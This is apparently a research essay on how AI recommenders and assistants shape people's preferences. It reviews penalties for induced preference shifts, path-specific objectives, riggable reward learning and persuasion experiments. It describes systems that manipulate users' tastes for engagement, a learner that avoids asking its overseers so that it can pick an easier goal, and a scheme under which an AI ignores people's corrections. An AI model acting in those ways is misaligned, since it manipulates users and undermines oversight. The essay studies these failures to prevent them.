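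To calculate a score, a researcher supposes that, without the influence, the person would have preferred a market, then supposes they would have preferred a concert, and measures how much the probability of a market changes.

| What happens during the month | Dependence on current want | Dependence on earlier want | Dependence on want without the mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa changes her mind for no particular reason in a fifth of months | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
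| Her friend convinces her, and the mayor sends nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The mayor's newsletter convinces her | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The last column distinguishes the friend from the mayor only because the researcher is assessing the mayor, and so counts anything the friend says as part of the natural course of events. The score would still be 0.8 if the friend lied, and it would fall to 0 if the mayor told the truth.

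In the first two rows, the researcher can ask Rosa what she wants, because the mayor did nothing. In the third row, Rosa never had the baseline preference, so someone has to predict it.

### Predicting tastes that nobody had

Companies that run recommender systems have long records of what they showed people and what people chose. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses such records to predict, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change its users' preferences.

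The records contain users' choices but not their tastes, so the researchers assume a rule for how tastes lead to choices. They then train a neural network to estimate a user's next taste from the user's history. Training adjusts the estimates until, combined with the rule, they predict what users picked. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it choose a list of items. They then simulate the user's pick, add it to the history and repeat the process.

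They would have liked to define the natural shift as the change in someone who could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can do that, so they instead simulate a user who gets random recommendations.

They don't try to define a bad change. They list a few "safe shifts" and treat any large departure from them as a reason to look more closely. One safe shift is no change from the initial taste, and the other is the natural shift. They measure the departure as

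*D* = Σ *E*[*u_t* · *x_t* − *u_t*^safe · *x_t*],

where *x_t* is the item the user picks at step *t*, *u_t* is the user's actual taste, and *u_t*^safe is the taste they would have had under the safe shift. The product of a taste and an item is the user's engagement with it. *D* is therefore large when someone enjoys things that they would not have enjoyed without the recommender.

To penalise such departures, Carroll and colleagues train a recommender on the sum of three engagement scores for the same recommendations. The scores are based on the user's actual tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had without the recommender.

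They tested this on simulated users who drift towards whatever tastes the recommendations make convenient. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which gives a recommender a reason to move people towards those tastes. The table shows average total engagement when training and scoring both use the simulation's true rules. The short-sighted recommenders consider only the next step.

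| Recommender | By actual taste | By initial taste | By natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty gets the most engagement, by shifting users' preferences so that they pick things they would have disliked without its influence. The penalty fixes this but lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

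Real developers wouldn't know the true rules, so Carroll and colleagues also scored the recommenders with the trained network. It still ranked the penalised long-term recommender above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised one's engagement, judged by natural taste, at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. That error makes a manipulative recommender look harmless, and with real users, developers would have no true figure to check it against.

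Random recommendations are also a doubtful substitute for no recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, but in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

Even a perfect forecast of what people would want without the influence would fail to rule out some bad influence. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. If nobody encourages him, he never finds out what it is like, so he keeps the ambition. A system that serves the preferences he would have had without its influence would therefore still push him into poetry.

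### Scoring the system as if tastes had kept to their course

Forbidding all influence on preferences, one of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared in 2024, often leaves inaction as the only option. A milder rule lets the system affect people's preferences but does not reward it for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this rule for *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Preferences are its main example, since few people would want to specify which preferences users ought to have.

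The method has four steps:

1. Separate the delicate part of the world, *Z*, from everything else. For a recommender, *Z* might be users' tastes, and the rest might include how often they visit.
2. Choose a default action, *ā*, and predict the course that *Z* would take after it. Call this *Z_ā*.
3. For each action *a* that the system might take, calculate the total score if *a* had its usual effects on everything else while *Z* followed *Z_ā*.
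4. Train the system to take the action with the highest score calculated in this way.

The objective is "path-specific" because it counts an action's effects along some causal paths and leaves out those that run through *Z*. A system with this objective has no incentive to control *Z*, according to the diagram test of Everitt and colleagues.

The streaming service from earlier shows the difference this makes. Serving the present taste scores 0.6 a round. Changing the taste first scores 0.2 a round for two rounds of new content and 0.9 a round after that. Suppose this user would have acquired the new taste anyway after round five of ten. Waiting for that scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.9 = 7.5, and changing the taste straight away scores 7.6, so an ordinary system would change it. Under a path-specific objective, the new content scores only 0.2 in each of the first five rounds, because the default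 user doesn't like it yet. Changing the taste early then scores 5.5, which is less than the 7.5 for waiting, so the service waits.

This also answers Kasirzadeh and Evans's complaint that a model of the original user goes out of date. The service can cater to the new taste from round six, when the user would have developed it on their own.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to predict the default course. The best is to simulate a trustworthy default policy. Developers who can't do that might use a rule for how people's tastes usually change, or assume that tastes stay the same.

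None of these can be fully checked by experiment, because the score describes a user who receives the new content but has the taste of someone who didn't. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that experiments can't identify such effects over more than one time step, even in principle. Developers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions.

### Influence without an incentive

In one of their examples, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the robot could push them into the river to get past. An ordinary robot pushes them in. A robot scored as if the person had stayed put gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route.

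The second robot also takes the short way if the person falls in for some other reason, or if it knocks them in by accident, as sometimes happens when Farquhar and colleagues make it act at random a tenth of the time. They think this flexibility is often desirable, since the damage is already done. The same flexibility is less comfortable with preferences, because a recommender that had changed someone's taste by accident would go on to benefit from the new taste and have no incentive to change it back.

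Such accidents may be common. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated ten types of user and ten types of article, and assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see. All three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, because a recommender that predicts well shows people the same topics again and again. Even a completely random recommender caused some drift.

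Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, *stability*, which means that actions with no manipulative aim are unlikely to do harm. They compare a system that is stable but manipulable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. They add that stability is hard to prove.

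*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a website that can show pictures of pandas or cats. Showing pandas would win the most clicks in the long run by changing what the user likes. A system that ignores this effect shows cats instead. But showing cats still affects the user's opinions, and nothing guarantees that this effect is harmless.

The effect could even be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a case in which the content a user finds most interesting is also the content most likely to radicalise them. A system that recommended the most interesting content would then tend to radicalise users, even though its objective didn't reward radicalising them.

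### Learning what people want without steering the answer

The systems discussed so far had people's preferences, or a model of them, from the start. Many systems have to learn these preferences while acting, which lets them influence what they learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will adopt whichever goal the parent names, and will get 10 points for banking or 1 for medicine.

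Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the learner can push it towards the goal that is easier to achieve. Formally, a process is *unriggable* if

Σ_*h* *P*(*h* | *π*) *E*[*R* | *h*]

is the same for every policy *π*, and stays so from any later point onwards. Here *h* is a possible history of actions and answers, and *E*[*R* | *h*] is the average goal, or reward function, that the learner would end up with after it. The learner can't change what it should expect to learn.

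Unriggability isn't quite enough. Suppose a program is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead of its own. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

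The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, which requires that

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ_*μ* *P*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*),

where *μ* is a complete description of how the learner's environment works. The environment determines the right goal, and the learner's history only provides evidence about which environment it is in. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents are sure to agree and the child doesn't yet know what they think. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds, for the average goal, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

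Armstrong and colleagues trained a learner in a small grid world where it could walk to some money, to a stethoscope, or to either parent to ask which career to choose. When both parents would have said "doctor", the learner avoided them. Without an answer, it counted each career as half right, so it took the money and scored 4.9 points by its own measure. Judged by the parents' answer, it scored −0.1, the penalty for taking one step. A system that never asks Rosa what she wants because it expects an inconvenient answer would be doing the same thing.

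Their remedy uses a baseline that excludes the system's influence. They describe three instructions to an AI about a reward written in an envelope. If the AI must pursue the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If it must pursue whatever the envelope says an hour from now, it can write the message itself. If it must pursue what the envelope *would have said* in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on, it again can't influence its goal, because its own message would be no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

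In the grid world, the right goal became whatever the mother would say if the learner followed a default plan of walking straight to her. The learner that knew both parents favoured medicine then went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

This remedy makes it harder to correct the AI's goal. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. If someone talks to the AI, sees a mistake in its goal and writes a new message, that message also wouldn't have existed without the AI, so an AI that strictly followed the third instruction would ignore it.

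### Harms's penalty for changing people's values

The factor that Harms added to protect people's values also compares them with a world in which the AI does nothing. His full 2024 score for a policy *π* was

corrigibility(*π*) = empowerment(*π*) × sim(*P*(*V* | *π*), *P*(*V* | *π₀*)).

*P*(*V* | *π*) is the probability distribution over the sets of values the person might have under the AI's policy *π*, and *π₀* is the *null policy*, under which the AI does nothing. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the distributions under *π* and *π₀* are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Harms gave the example *e*^(−*D*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

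If Rosa would naturally want a market in half the months and an AI's newsletter raises that to 98%, the similarity between her natural and influenced preferences is about 0.55, so the AI keeps only 55% of what it gained by empowering her.

The penalty can reduce a gain but never turn it into a loss. The form-filling course would raise Rosa's power from 0.4 to 0.49 but leave her wanting only markets. The similarity would be 0.5, so the AI's score for the course would fall from 0.09 to 0.045. The AI would still choose the course over doing nothing, which scores 0. But it would now prefer any course that raised her power above 0.445 without changing her values.

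Harms called the measure "perhaps overly" simple when he proposed it, because it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection. Even talking about the history of philosophy would count against the AI. The AI might also brainwash people into unlearning whatever they had picked up from it.

A commenter under the post added that the AI couldn't defend people against other manipulators, perhaps even if they asked it to. If a propagandist would have changed someone's values in the AI's absence, protecting that person moves their values away from the baseline. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI also couldn't let people use a general tool, such as a fortress, to protect themselves. In the extreme, it might manipulate them on behalf of whoever would have influenced them without it.

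The same commenter asked what the world would be like if the AI did nothing, which is hard to say for an AI that people have built to be useful. Harms had already noticed that the owners of an idle AI would probably switch it off and build another. If the second AI would have changed their values over the years, the first would have a reason to make the same changes. Carroll and colleagues, who also rely on a null policy in their 2024 paper, accept that it can be hard to define in practice. They think developers should be especially cautious about influence when the null policy is hard to define.

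### A minute of inaction, or an ordinary lesson

Harms replied that the comparison could cover a much shorter time. In Harms's example, the AI has a tiny chance each minute, say one in 10³⁰, of freezing until the next. The baseline is then what the person would value if the AI froze right now. That world is almost the same as ours, and nobody in it has had time to build a replacement. The AI could also build a fortress on request, because the fortress would hardly change anyone's values within the minute.

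This makes the counterfactual much easier to understand, but it misses slow influence. If the newsletter raised Rosa's share of market months from 50% to 98% one percentage point at a time, and each step had its own baseline, the similarity would never fall below 0.998. Making the same change all at once would lower it to 0.55. A minute-by-minute comparison would also barely detect the small, consistent nudges that Mitelut and colleagues simulated.

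Another commenter proposed that each instruction should carry an ordinary amount of influence. Someone who asks an AI to teach them philosophy expects to change their mind about something. The AI should influence them about as much as typical ways of teaching philosophy would, without preventing them from changing their mind or steering them with carefully chosen framings. If it isn't sure how much influence they want, it should ask.

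Harms liked the idea but worried about the details. He imagined a propagandist who pays AI systems to brainwash their users. An AI might teach philosophy in a way that hardly affected its user, then sell the unused influence to the propagandist. The commenter answered that both the kind and the amount of influence should be ordinary. The commenter also doubted that the AI should always refuse such an offer without asking the user, since an insurance company might pay an AI to talk a user out of smoking, and the user might be delighted.

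This proposal handles teaching better than any comparison with an inactive AI does, because it starts from what the person asked for. But developers would have to decide what is normal for every kind of request, rather than what would have happened without the influence. Harms suggested starting with a small set of familiar tasks, trying to identify everything that would count as manipulation in them, and training the AI to be passive elsewhere. His first critic feared that the examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, so that chance would determine which one the AI learned.

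### When the baseline has a shaper of its own

Removing one influence leaves the others in place. Lukes defined people's real interests as what they would want without the power they were subject to, whereas a null policy removes only the AI's influence. A random recommender has a similar limitation because somebody chose the catalogue it draws on, perhaps filling it with items people had learned to click on through earlier recommenders.

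Suppose the local paper has been printing false stories about concerts, and because of them Rosa would want a market in 98% of months without an AI. An AI that corrected the stories might bring her back to wanting each event half the time. Harms's example of a similarity function would multiply that AI's score by 0.28, a heavier penalty than the 0.55 for the newsletter that made the opposite change. A symmetrical function would penalise the two equally. An AI that repeated the paper's stories and left her wanting a market just as often would receive no penalty.

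## If every want has outside causes, which changes count against control?

Rosa's parents, her school and the towns she has visited helped shape her taste for markets, and the local paper may have too. If all her wants come from outside, it is hard to see why the mayor's newsletter should count against her control when her schooling doesn't. The economists John Kenneth Galbraith and Friedrich Hayek had much the same argument about consumer goods.

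### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Galbraith's *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, attacks the idea that producing more must be good because people want more. Galbraith imagines a man whom demons give a passion for silk shirts one morning and orange squash the next, and would applaud anyone who found him the goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and feeding them made them worse, the man might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith objects that production creates wants, both through advertising and because people copy their neighbours, so nobody can defend production by pointing to the wants it satisfies. He has no objection to frivolous wants as such.

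Hayek's *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) accepts that most wants have outside causes but denies that this makes them unimportant. Hayek thought that our only innate wants were probably for food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from other people. Nobody would want literature if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately give children a taste for it. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him, and he found it absurd to call it unimportant for that reason.

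Hayek is right about that, and one of Galbraith's own examples supports him. A man collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The pedestrians need beds as urgently as anyone, but the doctor deserves no credit for meeting a need he caused. This part of Galbraith's argument still holds, and it applies to any satisfaction measure. If the mayor creates a want in Rosa and then satisfies it, that is no evidence that the mayor has given her any power.

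Hayek also accused Galbraith of blurring the difference between influencing a want and determining it. Every producer tries to shape what people want, but consumers also hear from rival producers and see what other consumers do. He conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what people wanted.

That concession matters outside competitive markets. The mayor's newsletter may have no rival, and a recommender that chooses everything a user sees has closer to sole control than any soap manufacturer had. If the same system also shapes what other people want, their example won't provide the protection that Hayek thought it would soon give even someone under pressure from a single producer.

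### How closely the want follows the shaper

We can measure how strongly the mayor's preference determines Rosa's want by scoring the mayor again, with her want as the outcome instead of the event in the square. If a mayor who preferred concerts could sway her just as strongly, the dependence is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

If the friend who told Rosa about the traders would have told her the same facts whichever event the friend preferred, Rosa would want a market 98% of the time either way, and the score is 0. If the friend would have kept quiet when hoping for a concert, Rosa would then have wanted a market only half the time, and the score is 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48, even though everything the friend said was true.

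This separates the friend from the mayor without anyone having to work out what Rosa would want without any influence. It also distinguishes between teachers. Honest evidence for a false conclusion is hard to find, so a science teacher who sticks to the evidence has little choice about what the pupils come to believe. A literature teacher who could make a class love either Austen or Trollope has much more choice and would get a higher score.

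A high score shows that someone else controls what a person wants, but not whether the person has grounds for complaint. Few people would call the literature teacher sinister, for example. The score needs adapting for systems with no preferences of their own, such as the streaming service. A researcher could vary which taste is easiest to satisfy and see whether the user's taste changes to match.

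### Would she disown the want?

Philosophers of autonomy, or self-rule, often start from the person's own view. The simplest test is whether Rosa approves of wanting what she wants. Gerald Dworkin added the requirement that no influence has made her approval alien to her. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that someone can meet both conditions and still not be autonomous.

John Christman's tests look at how the want arose. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the version that Christman published in 1991. Applied to Rosa, it makes her autonomous in wanting a market if:

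- she didn't resist the development of this want while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks instead whether a person would disown a want if she knew how she came to have it. His example is a woman who discovers that she is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because people once kidnapped and tortured her. If she would reject her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. Disliking the history isn't enough to make a want non-autonomous, because someone can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out.

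The two versions can disagree. A fourteen-year-old whose teacher makes her read *Emma* may resist every page, but at thirty be grateful for the love of Austen it gave her. That love fails the 1991 test but passes the later one, and the later test seems to give the better result.

The later test does not yield one result for all advertising. A customer who learns that a campaign made her want a pair of shoes may laugh and still want them, while another may feel cheated. This variation is reasonable if the question is whether each person governs herself, but a researcher assessing the campaign would have to survey many customers.

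Reflection can also lead people to disown feelings that are truly their own. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's character Jude, who loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. When Jude reflects, he tells himself that he feels only a relative's friendly concern for her.

### Fitted to what is on offer

Elster's account of adaptive preferences concerns how wants adjust to the available options. When the fox can't reach the grapes, he stops wanting them through a process he neither chose nor noticed, unlike a person who deliberately trains herself to want less.

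This describes Bob well if he came to prefer farming just because the government had banned medical education. One sign would be that his old ambition returned when the ban ended. But he might instead have tried farming and discovered he loved it, in which case the ban led him to learn something.

Elster's account is less useful for Rosa. In case 3 the office holds only markets, and her wants shift towards them because of the newsletter rather than a process in her own mind. In case 4 the office would hold either event if she asked, so she has no restriction to adapt to. Most advertising is like case 4, since the shop also stocks the rival brand.

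### When approval comes with the want

A shaper can also change how people judge their own wants. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss an example of Mele's in which Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of a man who enjoys killing. She wakes wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she reflects on it, finds that it fits her new values perfectly, and kills the neighbour.

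Sally approves of her desire, so by a simple endorsement test it is her own. Asking whether she also approves of that approval doesn't help, because the psychologists could have implanted the second approval too. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, make the general point that manipulation can produce the agreement between a person's higher and lower preferences.

Christman answers that reflection doesn't count if something has distorted it in a way that guarantees the result. He mentions drugs, intimidation, and an education that leaves little opportunity to ask questions. Sally's reflection doesn't count by this test, because her new values determined in advance what she would think of them.

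A gentler case is less clear. Suppose the mayor's newsletter adds a column arguing that good neighbours let the town hall guide their tastes. Rosa reads it, later learns exactly how the newsletter changed her mind, and approves. The column raised the chance that she would approve from 30% to 90%. Ordinary education also makes some conclusions much more likely than others. Christman accepts that everyone's reflection is distorted in systematic ways and that his condition needs refining.

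John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that the control required for moral responsibility depends on how a person comes to act. As Fischer (2006) restates their account in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, the action must come from a process, or "mechanism", that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A mechanism such as ordinary deliberation responds to reasons if, roughly, it would lead the person to recognise good reasons for acting differently and to act on at least some of them.

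Responsiveness alone is not enough, because a manipulator may leave someone's reasoning intact and control how they use it, a possibility that *Selective Hard Compatibilism* describes. Vincent explains that Fischer and Ravizza added the ownership requirement to deal with manipulation. People make a mechanism their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and by accepting that they are fair targets for praise and blame. They must also base this view of themselves on the evidence in an appropriate way. (Fischer later said he was willing to consider dropping the part about praise and blame.)

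Sally had no chance to take responsibility for the mechanism she woke up with, so it isn't hers. Rosa reads the column and thinks about it as she always has, so her mechanism seems to be hers, and she is probably responsible for what she requests. But the mayor can still have arranged her request, so a test of responsibility can't be relied on to measure power.

In another of Mele's examples, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. Once a day a manipulator gives him a resistible urge to eat one, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether the urges come from a manipulator or arise in the normal way. Still, over the six months the manipulator will have caused Carl to eat about nine snacks.

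The table applies the tests to a teacher, an advertiser and a shaper who implants approval.

| Test | Teacher | Advertiser | Shaper who implants approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves of the want | Usually passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| The person would not disown it, knowing its history | Usually passes | Depends on the customer | Fails if the shaping guaranteed approval |
| It comes from the person's own responsive mechanism | Passes | Usually passes | Fails for Sally, passes for Rosa |
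| It was not merely fitted to the options | Passes | Usually passes | Passes if the options stay open |
| It does not follow the shaper's preference | Depends on the subject | Depends on rival influences | Fails |

The last test is the only one that the shaper fails in both Sally's case and Rosa's. It doesn't rely on the person's judgment, but a researcher applying it must know what the shaper would otherwise have done.

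### Asking people how they want to change

AI researchers have proposed similar tests. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to fixes based only on causes, including the path-specific method and the penalty for unnatural shifts. Some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, and Ashton and Franklin think the only way to tell whether they do is to learn their *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences.

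People sometimes wish their tastes were different. Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, and Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care about what changes them, and generally welcome self-development more than manipulation. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask permission first, as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show users its estimate of their tastes and let them correct it.

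Under this proposal the user sets the standard, so Rosa could welcome her friend's arguments and refuse the newsletter. Meta-preferences are also more stable than ordinary ones. A new burger restaurant may change what people want for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences first, and they don't know how hard that would be.

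The streaming service gives a rough idea of what a consent rule might achieve. Without one, spending two rounds on changing the user's taste was worthwhile from five rounds on. Suppose the user would refuse permission at first, but two rounds of programmes praising adventurous viewing would win them over. The user enjoys these only 20% of the time too. Over *T* rounds the service would then expect to score

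0.8 + 0.9(*T* − 4),

which beats 0.6*T* once *T* is at least ten. If the service also needed permission to change the user's attitude to permission, and two more such rounds would secure it, the threshold would be 15. Each extra layer of consent makes manipulation more expensive, but a service with a long enough horizon would still find it worthwhile.

The service would also word the request for permission, and the wording could affect the answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. A request to "broaden your tastes" would probably get more agreement than a request to "make you easier to please".

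### Limits on the course of change

Kanwal and Tran want to govern the whole course of a person's preferences over time, using five limits that they also call meta-preferences. Besides the caps on an AI system's influence and the requirement that the person not be too dissatisfied at the end, they propose:

- *Inner coherence*: the system may cause only so much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which run from passing urges to lasting values.
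- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference must not be expected to grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These limits would stop some of the newsletters. One that lied about concerts would break the rule on factual error, while the friend's true report would not. Kanwal and Tran say explicitly that this rule doesn't apply to moral disagreement, so the column about good neighbours could comply with it.

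Two of the limits favour a thorough shaper. If the newsletter changed only Rosa's taste in events, her new taste might conflict with her belief in making up her own mind. Adding the column would remove the conflict, making her more internally coherent and more likely to endorse the result at the end. Sally would do very well by both standards.

That leaves the caps on influence as the main safeguard. The column should exceed them, because changing Rosa's values as well as her tastes moves her further from the baseline. But someone has to choose the baseline and the size of the caps. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison in education may be a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They don't settle these choices or say which changes count as improvements.

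A system couldn't alter caps that its designers had fixed in advance, but it might affect the readings, because it has to infer people's preferences from what they say and do, and its own conduct influences both. An independent auditor who interviewed users without the system present would be harder to mislead, though the system would already have influenced those users.

### Putting the standard out of reach

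Before the first newsletter arrives, the town could ask Rosa what kinds of influence she would accept. She might accept true information from anyone and refuse anything designed to work without her noticing. That standard would allow her friend's influence and rule out the mayor's, without holding her to an old opinion about markets, so it is better than fixing her wants themselves. But it doesn't help if the mayor has already been influencing her for twenty years, and early standards can be bad ones. Someone whom a sect had taught to ignore outsiders would have ruled out the friend in advance.

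A second possibility is to consult other people's standards as well. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed. They think this helps when people change their minds through learning, but not when people's values drift or are shaped by an oppressive environment, since the new values are no better informed than the old. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

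Winning Rosa over would not change a standard that thousands of others had helped to write. The system would have to influence them too, which is harder, though not impossible if most of them use it. The town would also need a rule for when standards disagree. If every standard had to approve, the sect's pupil could keep out honest friends, and if one were enough, implanted approval would suffice. A researcher can report each verdict separately, but a system that has to act needs a rule for choosing between them.

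Finally, the town could let Rosa contest the change later. It could stop the newsletter, explain to her how it worked, present the case for concerts and wait. If she then objected, that would be strong evidence against the mayor. If she didn't, that would be much weaker evidence in the mayor's favor, because Sally wouldn't object either. Christman's revolutionary could turn against her devotion only because the kidnappers had left her with something to judge it by. People other than Rosa must therefore be able to ask for a review, because the person most likely to complain won't do so once the shaper has won her approval.

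## Can preference-shaping be measured in real people?

Before the town can review what the mayor did, someone has to show that the newsletter changed Rosa's mind, and Rosa may not know whether it did. To calculate a dependence measure, a researcher would have to set Rosa's preference to a concert, which nobody can do to a real person. But researchers can decide by lottery who receives the newsletter.

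Suppose they send it to 100 randomly chosen residents and withhold it from another 100. In the first group 98 people want a market, and in the second 50 do. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference of 48 is a fair estimate of the newsletter's effect. The second group also shows what residents would have wanted without the mayor, a baseline nobody could observe in Rosa. Random assignment avoids the problem with Crenson's comparison, in which the two cities differed in more than one way.

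The lottery supplies this baseline only for the group as a whole. The newsletter may have won over 48 people and put off nobody, or won over 50 and put off two, and the figures don't show who they were. The figures also don't show what happens to the square, because residents' wants would shift by 48 points whether the office ignores their requests (case 3) or follows them (case 4).

### Leaders who persuade their voters

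Elected politicians' positions tend to match public opinion, and the usual explanation is that politicians fear losing votes. But the same match would appear if voters adopted their politicians' positions.

Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, tested this with eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest. They first surveyed voters about issues where each legislator's position was likely to be unpopular, such as decriminalising marijuana. The legislators then wrote to randomly chosen constituents on official letterhead, taking a position the recipient had opposed or had no opinion about. About a week later, the researchers asked for the voters' views again in an apparently unrelated telephone survey. They scored agreement with the legislator as 1, indecision as 0.5 and disagreement as 0.

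In the first experiment, one legislator wrote to half of 1,146 voters. The letter raised the average score by 0.063 and the share of voters who agreed by 6.5 percentage points. In the second, seven other legislators wrote to everyone, but the control group's letter took no position on the issues. Stating a position with almost no justification raised the score by 0.039. Letters that added extensive arguments raised it by 0.022, an effect that could not be distinguished from zero or from that of the shorter letters. Voters did not think less of legislators who announced positions the voters had opposed.

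These are averages over everyone who was due to get a letter. In the first experiment, only a little over half of them remembered receiving one, so the effect on people who read it was probably larger. The interviewers reached only 33% of the original voters again in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

If the first legislator votes as announced, a satisfaction measure will count about six or seven more voters in every hundred as getting what they want, even though the letter didn't change the legislator's vote. This is a mild version of case 3. The experiments show that opinion can follow politicians, but not how much of the overall match arises this way. They also don't show whether the legislators would have voted differently if their constituents had held firm, because nobody randomised the legislators' votes.

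The voters may have had good reason to change their minds. Broockman and Butler suggest that people may defer to legislators who know more about the details. In that case the voters resemble Rosa listening to a well-informed friend, except that most of the letters' effect doesn't seem to have come from the information in them.

### An influence that outlasts its source

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used a similar lottery to assign American users of the social network X to one of two feeds. In the summer of 2023, they paid these users to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. One feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The other used X's algorithm, which added posts from other accounts and changed the order. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the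 algorithm beforehand.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political views in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other party didn't measurably change.

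Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow more accounts run by conservative activists, and users who switched it off kept following those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. They acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed might also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

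Given this result, removing the shaper may not recover a baseline. If the town stopped the newsletter and Rosa still wanted markets a month later, that wouldn't show that the newsletter had never influenced her, because she might by then have joined the market's mailing list. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using a comparison group that never received the newsletter, but the group has to exist before the influence spreads to everyone.

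### What a ten-minute conversation changes

Chatbots are easier to study than politicians because researchers can assign thousands of people to talk to a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people almost 12 points further than a control conversation did. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

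*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared newer models with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

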